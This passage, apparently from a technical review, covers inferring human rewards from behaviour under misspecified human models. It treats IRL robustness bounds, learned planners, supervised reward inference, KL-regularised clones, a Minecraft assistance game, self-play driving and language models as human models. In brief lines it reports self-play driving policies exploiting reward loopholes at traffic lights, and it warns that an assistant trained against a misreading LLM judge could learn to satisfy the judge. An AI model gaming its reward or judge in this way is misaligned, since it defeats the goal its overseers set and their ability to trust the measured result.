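With unlimited data, the inferred θ̃ fits the person's actions better than θ* does under the assumed model, but it can't fit them better than her real policy does. So moving from θ* to θ̃ raises the average log-probability by at most the divergence. Because of the curvature, a move of length x to the peak raises it by at least (c/2)x². Therefore (c/2)x² is at most the divergence, which gives the bound. This argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, which the analyst can inspect, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the real policy too.

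In the café example, c is 0.106 and the divergence is 0.045, so the squared error is at most 0.85 by the theorem. The actual squared error is (1.5 − 0.83)² = 0.44. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The constant c reflects how much a person's actions depend on what she wants. If R could be any number, c would be 0 even for the plain Boltzmann formula, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. This is because a driver who loves the river almost always goes there, whether it is worth 20 or 30 to her.

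The condition can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give an example in a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. To picture this, suppose the road north leads to both a cinema worth θ and a concert hall worth 10 − θ, and the road east leads to something worth 6. A driver who goes north probably has a strong preference for either the cinema or the concert hall, but the observer can't tell which. The likelihood has two equally high peaks, so a very small error in the human model can determine which one the observer picks.

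For specific mistakes, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself. If the model has the wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A similar formula covers wrong transition probabilities. These formulas show that the error disappears as the mistake does, but they are very loose. For the café they allow a divergence of 96, when the real one is 0.045 and a model that tossed a coin between the two roads could never exceed 0.69.

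### Grid worlds, a lunar lander and ten people

The experiments tested whether the error in the inferred reward grows smoothly for mistakes that people plausibly make. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. They slipped in an unintended direction on 30% of moves. Some underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal past the lava. Others were too impatient and preferred the waypoint. The program had to infer the value of the goal, and it treated both groups as noisily optimal. In all three worlds, a small divergence between the program's model and the simulated person came with a small error in the reward, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

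The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one world, the same mistake about slipping led to a larger reward error than in the others, but it also changed behavior more.

Hong and colleagues then used a version of Lunar Lander in which the program infers the landing pad's position from how someone flies. They found the same pattern with simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their engines and with those who were still learning to fly.

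In the last test, ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled recordings by behavior cloning. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The cloned policy served as the true person, π*. The assumed model followed the cloned policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α rose from 0 to 1, the divergence and the error in the inferred position both fell, and a small divergence never came with a large error.

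Mixing in more of the true policy can only bring a model closer to it, so the divergence had to fall. The real finding is that the reward error also fell, which was not guaranteed. However, a mixture always contains the right mistakes, only with lower probability. Researchers who improve a human model usually add one known bias at a time, and this may make the model worse if it still lacks another bias that offsets the first. Pooling ten people into one policy also averages away their individual habits, and each experiment inferred only a single number.

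### Which mistakes are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines exactly which differences between a person's assumed and actual behavior leave the inferred reward as good as the true one. The program assumes a behavioral model f, which turns a reward into a policy, but the person follows another model, g. With unlimited data, the program finds a reward R̃ for which f(R̃) matches the observed policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward. The model f is robust to this mistake if R̃ is always equivalent to R*.

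Two rewards can be equivalent in a loose sense, if they have the same optimal policies, or in a strict sense, if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a driver's true order of preference among three roads is A, B, C, but she overrates C and so takes A on 50% of mornings, B on 20% and C on 30%. A Boltzmann model infers the order A, C, B, which matches her true preferences in the loose sense but not the strict one. An assistant using this model will correctly recommend A, but if A closes, it will wrongly recommend C over B.

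The Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values meets the looser standard for a large class of people, those who take every action at least occasionally and take the best actions most often in every state. It meets the stricter standard only for people who follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, though β can have any value. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any mistake.

Reward inference can go wrong even when the person follows one common version of Boltzmann rationality and the observer assumes the other. Suppose one road leads straight to work, and another forks into two equally good routes that are each worth 0.3 less. Someone who chooses by soft Q-values takes the forking road with probability 0.597, because the choice at the fork adds log 2 = 0.693 to its value. An observer who assumes optimal Q-values will conclude that the forking road is better.

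| What the observer gets wrong about a Boltzmann chooser | Guaranteed to find the best policy? | Guaranteed to rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of errors, if the best action is still the likeliest in every state | Yes | No |
| Soft or optimal Q-values | No | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| The transition probabilities | No | No |

With unlimited data from one environment, a wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With limited data, an observer who overestimates β becomes confident too early. Villin and colleagues, who fit a reward to demonstrations from several environments, report that their guarantees still hold when β is wrong, but with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

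The theorem also requires one β for everything the person does. Suppose an observer learns how much a commuter values scenery by watching her drive, and how much she values comfort by asking her to compare pairs of cars. Her true weight for each is 1, but she drives carelessly (β = 0.5) and answers questions carefully (β = 2). If the observer assumes β = 1 for both, he infers a weight of 0.5 for scenery and 2 for comfort. He then believes comfort matters four times as much to her as scenery, and he may recommend the wrong road. An observer who combines different types of feedback therefore has to estimate how noisy each one is relative to the others.

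A wrong discount factor does more harm. In the café example, the observer who overestimated the driver's patience inferred a reward that fits her choices perfectly but ranks the café above the river. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee is possible for any behavioral model in which shaping leaves behavior unchanged, except in trivial environments where actions make no difference. That includes all the usual models. They find this surprising, because analysts often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterward which one a person used.

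A parallel result covers the transition probabilities, so the observer must know what the person thinks her actions will do. He must also know which options she was choosing from. Assuming that the commuter knew about route B when she had never heard of it is a mild version of this error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong list of the person's options was in some cases catastrophic for the inference.

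### Why some results are hopeful and others are not

The 2022 results are all-or-nothing, so a reward that is very slightly wrong counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would lead to nearly correct rankings, but left this to later work. In the 2024 paper, they replaced the two standards with a distance between rewards and concluded, more pessimistically, that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

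For example, a driver gains 900 on entering a certain district and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. With her discount factor of γ = 0.9 these cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so she drives through the district half the time if the other road is worth 0. An observer who knows the loss but assumes γ = 0.91, an error of only 0.01, infers a gain of 910. An assistant that plans with this inferred gain and her real discount factor expects 910 − 900 = 10 from each trip through the district, so it will send her that way even after the city adds a toll that costs her 5.

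This doesn't contradict the bound by Hong and colleagues, which grows with the largest possible reward and so allows big errors here. But real drivers probably don't have rewards this large that almost cancel each other out. A guarantee for every conceivable reward function must cover such rewards, but they never arise in an experiment with one unknown number.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that negative results may no longer hold when the family of rewards is restricted. For example, if only one transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor γ is harmless because γ doesn't affect which policies are best. They also note that a guarantee for a set of likely rewards is enough in practice, provided that the true reward is probably in the set and the program searches within it.

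Identifiability is another source of disagreement. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and they treat ambiguity as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate (2024) study ambiguity and misspecification in one framework in their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The two problems interact because shaping that has no effect on behavior at the assumed γ can change it at the real one. In the district example, gaining 910 and then losing 1,000 cancels out at γ = 0.91, but at γ = 0.9 it is worth 10 per trip.

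They also measure errors differently. Skalse and Abate point out that the distance between two rewards, treated as lists of numbers, can be misleading. Doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing what anyone should do. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for turning left are very close, yet they call for opposite turns. Their measure removes shaping and similar changes from each reward, scales what is left to length 1 and takes half the distance between the two results. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike, and for a single choice between two roads it is 1 when they disagree.

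Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist, but the choice of measure matters less in their experiments. The unknown was the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, and a small error in either usually has little practical effect. Their optimism seems justified for problems like these, with a few meaningful parameters and people whose biases change their behavior gradually, but it doesn't extend to a neural network that can represent almost any reward.

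### Demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

One way to avoid a wrong model of people's errors is to specify only how large the errors could be, not their pattern. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the analyst to state the most reward each demonstrator could be losing compared with the best policy. Each of these limits rules out some reward functions, and the method keeps those consistent with all the demonstrators.

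Suppose that ten drivers choose between a fast and a slow road, and the values of the two roads add up to 1. Nine drivers take the slow road, and the analyst believes that each of them may lose up to 0.8 by choosing the worse road. The tenth driver is an expert who loses at most 0.05, and she takes the fast road. Her choice implies that the fast road is worth at least 0.475, and the other nine choices imply that it is worth at most 0.9. If the analyst instead used a Boltzmann model with one β for everybody, he would conclude that the slow road is better, because most drivers took it.

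Giving each demonstrator a separate β does not always solve the problem. Kim and colleagues construct data on which a maximum entropy method with these coefficients keeps a fixed error, while their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. The same is true of a method that learns from rankings of the demonstrators.

They also prove that the method can work without any near-optimal demonstrator. This requires that, for every reward that would make the truly best behavior look bad, some demonstrator's record rules it out and that demonstrator falls short of optimal by almost as much as the analyst declared. A mediocre driver is therefore informative if the analyst knows how far her driving falls short of the best.

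However, this knowledge is hard to get. If the declared loss is too small, the method discards the true reward, and if it is too large, the demonstrations rule out very little. Kim and colleagues describe the approach as model-free, and it doesn't assume a probability for every action, but the declared losses are still assumptions about how far people fall short of what they want, and behavior alone can't confirm them. A reward that is the same everywhere is also consistent with any behavior, so the analyst needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

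### Information that the observer lacks

A person can also look careless because she knew something that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, 25% of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the data don't include blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. At β = 1, it would put B's advantage at log 3 ≈ 1.1. The model then predicts the overall share of each treatment perfectly, but an assistant that acted on the inferred reward would give every patient B.

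The records fit both explanations. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and ask how much information must be missing for this to be true. Their program works in two phases:

1. It fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data with maximum causal entropy IRL.
2. It freezes that reward and looks for the smallest additional reward for each patient that would make the recorded treatments look close to optimal.

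The additional reward stays fixed for the whole course of treatment and varies smoothly with the recorded measurements, so it can't explain each decision separately. Its size indicates the minimum that could be missing. A large value suggests that an analyst should collect better data before relying on the inferred reward. The program can't identify blood pressure as the missing fact.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. They report that the additional reward grew as they removed more information, and that removing unimportant information had little effect. But the method would count any mistakes the doctors made as missing information. Standard IRL makes the opposite assumption about unexplained decisions.

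### When good predictions support an inferred reward

The divergence in the bound by Hong and colleagues compares the person with the model *at her true reward*, but an analyst who checks predictions on new data normally uses the reward he has just fitted. The bound therefore does not guarantee that a model which predicts well also infers the reward well. In the café example, the fitted model has a divergence of exactly 0, so it would predict next year's mornings at that junction as well as anyone could, even though its reward is wrong.

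Predictive accuracy is therefore good evidence in two situations. In the first, the researchers know what the person wants, as in a game with stated rules, and give the model the true reward before it predicts. If the model predicts well, and the person's actions depend strongly enough on the reward, the same model should infer rewards well on similar tasks. The actions of a commuter who drives mostly by habit don't depend on the reward strongly enough.

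The other situation is a changed environment, such as a new bridge that lets the driver reach the river as quickly as the café. She now chooses the river with probability 0.622, since it is worth 1.5 to her, while the fitted model predicts 0.458. About 35 mornings are enough for this gap to be twice its standard error, whereas no number of mornings at the old junction would have revealed a problem.

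The same applies to the person with 99 days of boring work. Suppose each program assigns its predictions a probability equal to its accuracy, which is 0.99 for the program that models her as enjoying the work and 0.98 for the one that includes her goal. Over the 100 days, the data favor the wrong program by about 67 to 1. Then a shortcut to the goal appears and she takes it. The right program gave this a probability of 0.98 and the wrong one gave it 0.01, so this one day favors the right program by 98 to 1, which outweighs the previous 100 days combined. Steinhardt and Evans use the shortcut to argue that even an analyst who only wants good predictions should worry about a wrong reward.

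A change helps only if the rival rewards imply different behavior after it. Villin and colleagues choose environments for demonstrations by calculating how strongly behavior in each one depends on the uncertain aspects of the reward. The same calculation could also help an analyst find a hard test.

If the model fails such a test, the inferred reward may still be correct. The driver may not have heard about the bridge, or may make different mistakes on unfamiliar roads. A success supports the reward and the human model together, and it is stronger evidence if the analyst settled on both before the change.

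A model that predicts a person's behavior in every environment could still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior well in a wide range of situations, yet most people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it. One possible solution, which they attribute to several authors, is to predict what people would choose after thinking for a long time, consulting experts or trying out the options. Bob's choice after a month of reflection may be better evidence of what he values than his continued smoking, but it is still difficult to turn this idea into a workable algorithm.

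## Learning from data how rewards lead to behavior, from 2019

A hand-written model of bias helps only if the analyst has chosen the right bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from recorded behavior instead. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but works late nights and still misses the deadline. A program that models people as underestimating how long work takes can infer that she wanted to finish on time. If the program instead explains her late nights by hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that she enjoys them, and an assistant relying on it might delete the paper so she can write it again.

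### Training a planner and running it backward

Shah and colleagues represent the person's planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The network is therefore a reward-conditioned human model whose details come from data. They use a *value iteration network*, which repeats a calculation much like the equation for optimal values. Each round updates every square's value from the values of the squares around it. Training sets how much each neighbor counts, so the network can learn, for example, to plan as if slips were rarer than they are.

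The calculation is differentiable, so the program can compute how a small change in any weight or reward would change the predicted policy. If the reward is known, the program adjusts the network's weights until the predictions match the recorded behavior. Once the planner is trained, the program can keep the weights fixed and adjust the reward instead.

The *known-rewards method* first trains the planner on tasks whose rewards the researchers know, then infers the rewards behind new behavior. Reddy and colleagues had used the same order, but they estimated only what people believe their actions do. The planner network can also learn other mistakes, such as looking only a few steps ahead.

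The method assumes that people make the same mistakes on both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

The *near-optimal-start method* needs no known rewards. Training the planner and the rewards together from scratch could produce a model of a person who wants the opposite of what she gets and plans badly, which is the negated pair that Armstrong and Mindermann described. To avoid this, the method first trains the planner network to copy a simulated optimal agent. It uses that network to make a first estimate of the rewards, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Starting with a near-optimal planner builds in the normative assumption that people roughly do what they want.

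### How much the learned planner helped

For the tests, Shah and colleagues simulated people walking through random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that gave a reward or a penalty. Some acted optimally. Others gave in to temptation, took long detours to avoid it, looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Each of these six types also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula. The program received 8,000 policies, and in the known-rewards method 7,000 of them came with their rewards.

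Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured what fraction of the highest possible true reward the resulting plan earned. In another test, reported in the last column of the table below, they moved the walls, kept the rewards, and checked how often the inferred planner and reward together predicted the person's next action.

| How the program models the person | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, optimal person | Reward earned, optimal person with noise | Actions predicted, optimal person |
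|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann choices | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| Known-rewards method | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| Near-optimal-start method | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |

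On average, learning the planner earned 7 to 10 percentage points more reward than assuming Boltzmann choices, and 19 to 23 more than assuming optimal ones. Shah and colleagues were cautious about this result because, for an optimal person, an exact planning calculation earned 98.1% of the possible reward, about ten points more than either learned planner. They concluded that the network loses more reward through imprecision than it gains through flexibility, and recommended an approach between learning everything and building in the biases psychologists already know about.

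The paper's results favor learning a little more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner beat the learned ones on all six people without noise, including the five biased ones. But it did much worse on most of the noisy people, and the learned planners did better over all twelve. So the caution applies mainly to people whose choices contain little noise. A more serious limitation is that every person in the study was simulated, and it is hard to collect thousands of complete policies from real people.

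### Good predictions from a meaningless reward

The version without the near-optimal start predicted actions better than any other, for all twelve simulated people. Its rewards were nearly worthless, and earned the same 2.6% whichever person it had watched. The exact planner shows the opposite pattern for the optimal person, with an excellent reward and predictions barely better than the 20% that guessing among five actions would give. (Shah and colleagues point out that several actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult for every method.)

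A planner and a reward learned together only have to fit each other, so the reward can use any encoding that the planner learns to match. For example, if the planner network happens to move toward low numbers, training will put low numbers on the squares the person likes. The pair will then predict her behavior well, but an ordinary planner, which seeks high numbers, will go the wrong way.

When the human model is fixed in advance, moving the walls can reveal that a learned reward is wrong. It didn't do so here, because the learned planner turned the learned reward into behavior in the same peculiar way on the new maps. So if we learn both the reward and the planner from the same behavior, we can't rely on accurate predictions in new environments to show that the reward is right.

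### Learning the reward directly from behavior

Running a learned planner backward involves two approximations, first in the planner and then in the search for a reward that fits. *Supervised Reward Inference* skips the planner and trains a network to go from behavior to reward. Each training task comes with recordings of behavior, T₁ to T_N, and with the true reward R at a sample of states S. One part of the network, f, condenses the recordings into a list of numbers. Another part, g, takes that list and a state, and estimates the reward there. Training minimizes the average squared error,

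E[(g(S, f(T₁, …, T_N)) − R(S))²].

The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the true rewards among all training tasks with the same recordings. The network therefore learns the mean of a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the mix of tasks in the training data.

Suppose the training data cover many commuters who have taken route A twice. A is worth 1 more than B to commuters who value scenery and 1 less to those who value speed, and both tastes are equally common. If commuters choose anew each morning by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the network learns to estimate that A is worth 0.762 more than B to those who have taken it twice. If they choose a habit once and depart from it one morning in ten, as in the earlier example, it learns to estimate 0.451. In both cases it learns this from the data, without being told how the commuters choose.

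The paper proves that with unlimited training data the inferred reward converges to this posterior average, and that a machine acting on it earns as much, on average, as the recorded behavior allows. The second part extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about acting on the average reward. The proof needs several conditions:

- The sets of states and actions are closed and bounded, total rewards are bounded, and the reward has no sudden jumps from one state to the next.
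- The outputs of the possible networks can't change too abruptly, one of these networks computes the posterior average, and training finds the best one.
- The training recordings come from the same distribution as the later ones, and the labeled states cover everywhere the machine might go.

The theorem's guarantee of the best inference depends mainly on the requirement that the distributions match, so it covers only people like those in the data. If the researchers collected their data from drivers who all knew about route B, the network will infer the wrong preferences for the commuter who has never heard of it, just as a hand-written model would.

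### What the tests covered

The main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic arm. Scripts controlled the arm, and some of its behavior was deliberately wrong. In one version, the arm always reached for a spot displaced from the goal, in the extreme case the goal's mirror image. This interfered little with inferring the goal, because a network can learn a consistent error from labeled examples and correct for it. Random movement interfered more, because it destroys information about the goal.

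In another version, the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the recorded arm only reached toward the target, like a person pointing. A new arm trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Arms trained with methods that imitate behavior or assume it is close to optimal ended no nearer to the goal than they started.

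These results used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. With 80 tasks and 1,000 labeled states each, and an arm that circled a wrong position, the method still covered 79% of the distance on simple reaching but only 27% on picking and placing. Some failures came from states that the labels didn't cover, where the network could assign falsely high rewards that the new arm could exploit. Picking and placing also has a large reward that appears suddenly on success, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

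On Shah and colleagues' grids, the direct method matched or beat the known-rewards method for every simulated person and came close to the maximum. This suggests that the planner network caused much of the loss in 2019. The result doesn't show that the method can handle real human error, because the tests again used only simulated people.

Training on data from real people requires a source of known rewards. The simulator provided them in all of these experiments, and the paper leaves estimating them from ratings, preferences or facial expressions as an open problem. Interpreting each of these signals requires its own model of the human. For instance, to infer a reward from a comparison of two clips, the analyst must decide whether people judge by total reward or by regret. Paying people to pursue a stated goal avoids this problem, but the network then learns how people behave when they are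 paid.

### What a direct map gives up

Supervised Reward Inference outputs a reward, not probabilities of human actions, so an analyst would have to add a planner to forecast what the commuter will do when route A closes. An optimal planner would produce forecasts in which the commuter makes no mistakes, even though the method was designed to allow for mistakes. The paper also describes a variant that predicts actions, but it learns the *best* actions, which a machine would then carry out.

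With a direct map from recordings to rewards, the analyst also loses a way to notice that something is wrong. When a walker sidesteps a spill, Fisac and colleagues' robot lowers its confidence in its model because the model gave that step a low probability. A direct map produces no such probability, so it returns a reward for any recording, including one of a person unlike anybody in the training data.

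### Cloned policies that lean toward a goal

A network can also learn people's habits from data while a formula supplies the goal. The usual recipe is

π(a | s; θ) ∝ π_clone(a | s) exp(Q(s, a; θ)/λ),

where π_clone is a policy cloned from human recordings. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed this approach, known as piKL, for board games. They assume a player who wants a high value but pays a price for departing from what people normally do. In a single state, such a player maximizes

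Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / π_clone(a)].

The second sum is the KL divergence from the clone. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives log π(a) = log π_clone(a) + Q(a)/λ plus a constant, which is the formula above. A large λ keeps π close to the clone, and a λ near zero makes the player almost always choose the best move. If the clone gives every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ.

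Suppose 90% of a city's drivers take road B and 10% take road C. If C is worth 2 more than B to a particular driver and λ = 1, the formula multiplies the clone's 1 to 9 odds of taking C by e² = 7.39, so she takes C with probability 0.451. The Boltzmann formula would give 0.881.

The clone also changes what we can infer from her choices. Suppose C is worth either 2 more or 2 less to her than B. Under the Boltzmann formula, either choice raises the odds that she prefers the option she took by a factor of 7.4. With the clone, taking C raises those odds by a factor of 30, while taking B, as most drivers do, raises them by a factor of only 1.8. Following the crowd is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants, which seems right. But if most drivers take B because it is better, the clone already reflects that advantage, and an analyst who also includes all of it in Q counts it twice.

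Jacob and colleagues tested whether a clone, a network trained to imitate human players, predicts human moves better when it also favors winning moves. In chess, they started with clones of players at a given rating and added a search that looks ahead but stays close to the clone's own predictions. The share of human moves predicted correctly rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100, from 52.4% to 52.9% around 1500, and from 53.2% to 54.3% around 1900. In Go it rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but exceed the statistical error of about 0.1 points. They are largest for the strongest chess players, which fits the idea that good players look further ahead in ways a clone fails to capture. When the search favored winning too strongly, its predictions were worse than those of the clone alone.

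The new players were also much stronger, winning more than 85% of their games against the plain clone. In Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, the leaning policy predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) later varied λ to simulate players of different skill. The reward in these games is always for winning, so the experiments test only prediction, not inference of what a player wants.

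### Helping people build houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used such a policy in an assistance game, where a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows at first. The person builds a house in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, and θ specifies the finished house block by block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The reward is +1 for correctly placing or removing a block and −1 for doing so incorrectly.

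They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included an expert helper, and trained clones on the recordings. Both the players and the clones were shown the planned house as a transparent blueprint. The clones here therefore depend on θ, which makes them reward-conditioned human models learned from data. The researchers compared eight human models, including the four below. Cross entropy is minus the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the player's actual next action, so lower is better.

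| Human model | Cross entropy, players building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, close to Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero-style planning | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone trained on all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| The same clone, leaning toward the goal | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 80% | 95% |

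The purely reward-based models predicted people badly, as Boltzmann rationality did in Overcooked. The plain clone predicted the next action best but built far more slowly than people do. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that its small errors accumulate, since one misplaced block leads to a situation that isn't in the recorded data. Biasing the model toward the goal makes it slightly less accurate on single actions but brings its overall progress close to that of real players, which is more useful for a simulated partner in training.

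The program's search measures the distance from the clone in the opposite direction from the sum above. The resulting probabilities are λ π_clone/(α − Q), with α chosen so that they add up to 1, and the exponential formula only approximates them. Jacob and colleagues had found that the direction mattered little for their purposes.

The assistant infers the house with a part of its network that learns to predict the block at each location from everything both players have done so far. This avoids inverting the human model with Bayes' rule, which would mean weighing every possible house. The training data come from simulated games in which the human model builds a known house. Supervised Reward Inference uses the same idea, but here the human model generates the labeled examples. This solves the shortage of known rewards, though it also passes on every error in the human model.

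In a study, real people needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others.

This is good evidence that a model learned partly from data can support both prediction and inference well enough to be useful. But the people in the study tried only the assistant trained with the leaning clone, so we can't tell from their ratings how much the lean contributed. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the human models only by pairing each assistant with simulated players, and in those tests the leaning clones seemed to produce the best assistants. The people in the study also had a blueprint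 in front of them, so their goals were more definite than people's goals usually are.

### Drivers trained without any people

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a single driving policy that takes adjustable reward weights as an input. The simulator, Gigaflow, fills towns with up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same network. Each agent receives its own random weights for things like reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in its lane and stopping at red lights. It learns to drive well by those weights, without seeing the other agents' weights. After 1.6 billion simulated kilometers, the network can drive cautiously or aggressively depending on its weights. For example, lowering the weight on stopping at red lights makes it more likely to run them.

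This has the form of a reward-conditioned human model, with the weights as θ. It would be quick to invert, because an analyst could feed in many sets of weights and see which make a recorded driver's actions most probable, without solving a planning problem for each set. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues didn't do this. They used no human data in training and chose the weights themselves. Nobody appears to have published a fit of such weights to individual human drivers since.

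They did compare the policy with people overall, using a public test of how realistic simulated traffic is. It scored 0.62, ahead of several methods trained on recorded driving. That is impressive for a policy trained without human driving data, but the test measures traffic in general, so the score doesn't show that any setting of the weights describes a particular driver.

Later work gives reasons for doubt. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The reward weights produced the intended variety of styles, and the cars negotiated intersections without collisions in its test scenes. But the policies also ignored stop signs, exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues,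 2026) warns that cars that only meet copies of themselves can settle on conventions that work well with each other but not with people. The paper's remedy is to reward safe progress toward a goal and penalize departures from a small set of human recordings. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly anchors its drivers to a large model of human traffic, and both methods closely resemble the leaning clone.

Even a good fit would need careful interpretation. If a driver rolls through one stop sign in ten because she doesn't notice it, we would infer from the fitted weights that she cares little about stop signs.

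### A language model as the human model

A language model can predict what a person will do next from a description of their goals in ordinary words. This makes it a reward-conditioned human model, with the description in place of θ. The proposal is to invert the model with Bayes' rule. Suppose it assigns a commuter's recorded week of trips a probability of 0.06 when prompted that she loves the river, and 0.02 when prompted that she wants to arrive early. With equal priors, the probability that she loves the river is 0.75. A machine could then pursue the inferred goal better than the person does.

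This approach is attractive because text describes people in great detail, including their mistakes. Unlike a list of reward weights, a prompt can also state a person's beliefs, such as that she has never heard of route B.

The main difficulty is how to represent the reward. The language model takes a description in words, but a machine built to maximize the reward must have a number for every outcome. What a person wants may be too complicated to put into words, or may require a description unlike anything in the model's training text, where its predictions could be poor. Searching through possible descriptions is also hard, and a short list of candidates helps only if it includes the right one. The old ambiguity remains, because "she loves the river" and "she hates the river but thinks this road avoids it" may predict the same trips.

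Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to partly address the first difficulty, which is to train chatbots in an assistance game where θ is a written description of a task. A prompted language model plays the user, and a second language model judges at the end whether the assistant has completed the task, which turns the description into a numerical score. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. They haven't tried this scheme. If the judge misreads the descriptions, the assistant will learn to satisfy the judge rather than to complete the tasks as described.

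The alternative is to show a language model what somebody did and ask it what they want, which corresponds to the direct map from behavior to reward. This is simpler, but the training data is probably worse. People write a lot about what others do, but they write less about why, and less accurately.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests this kind of direct question with block-stacking puzzles. A language model is given the first few moves and rates how likely each of several listed final arrangements is. In one sample, the only move shown was putting down block D, and the model rated all the arrangements equally likely because the move didn't favor any of them. In another, it favored the arrangement whose next steps would follow naturally from the move shown. The reasoning in these samples is sensible, but the problem is simplified because the true goal is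 always on the list.

### Predicting choices without a goal

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, worked on the other half of the problem, predicting what people do. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in many psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a text account of the experiment. That text may include instructions about what earns points, but the model has no separate input for what the participant wants, so there is no θ to solve for.

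The critique *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well, and that its internal representations came to match human behavior more closely during training. It questions, on theoretical grounds, whether reproducing behavior points to a deeper similarity with the human mind, which is Binz and colleagues' basis for presenting the model as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

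Even perfect predictions of someone's choices don't show which choices are mistakes. Christiano described this gap in reward inference with his lookup table.

A fair test of a language model as a human model would score how well it infers what people want and how well it predicts what they do, using the same people for both and people whose goals the researchers know. No study from 2026 appears to report both scores.
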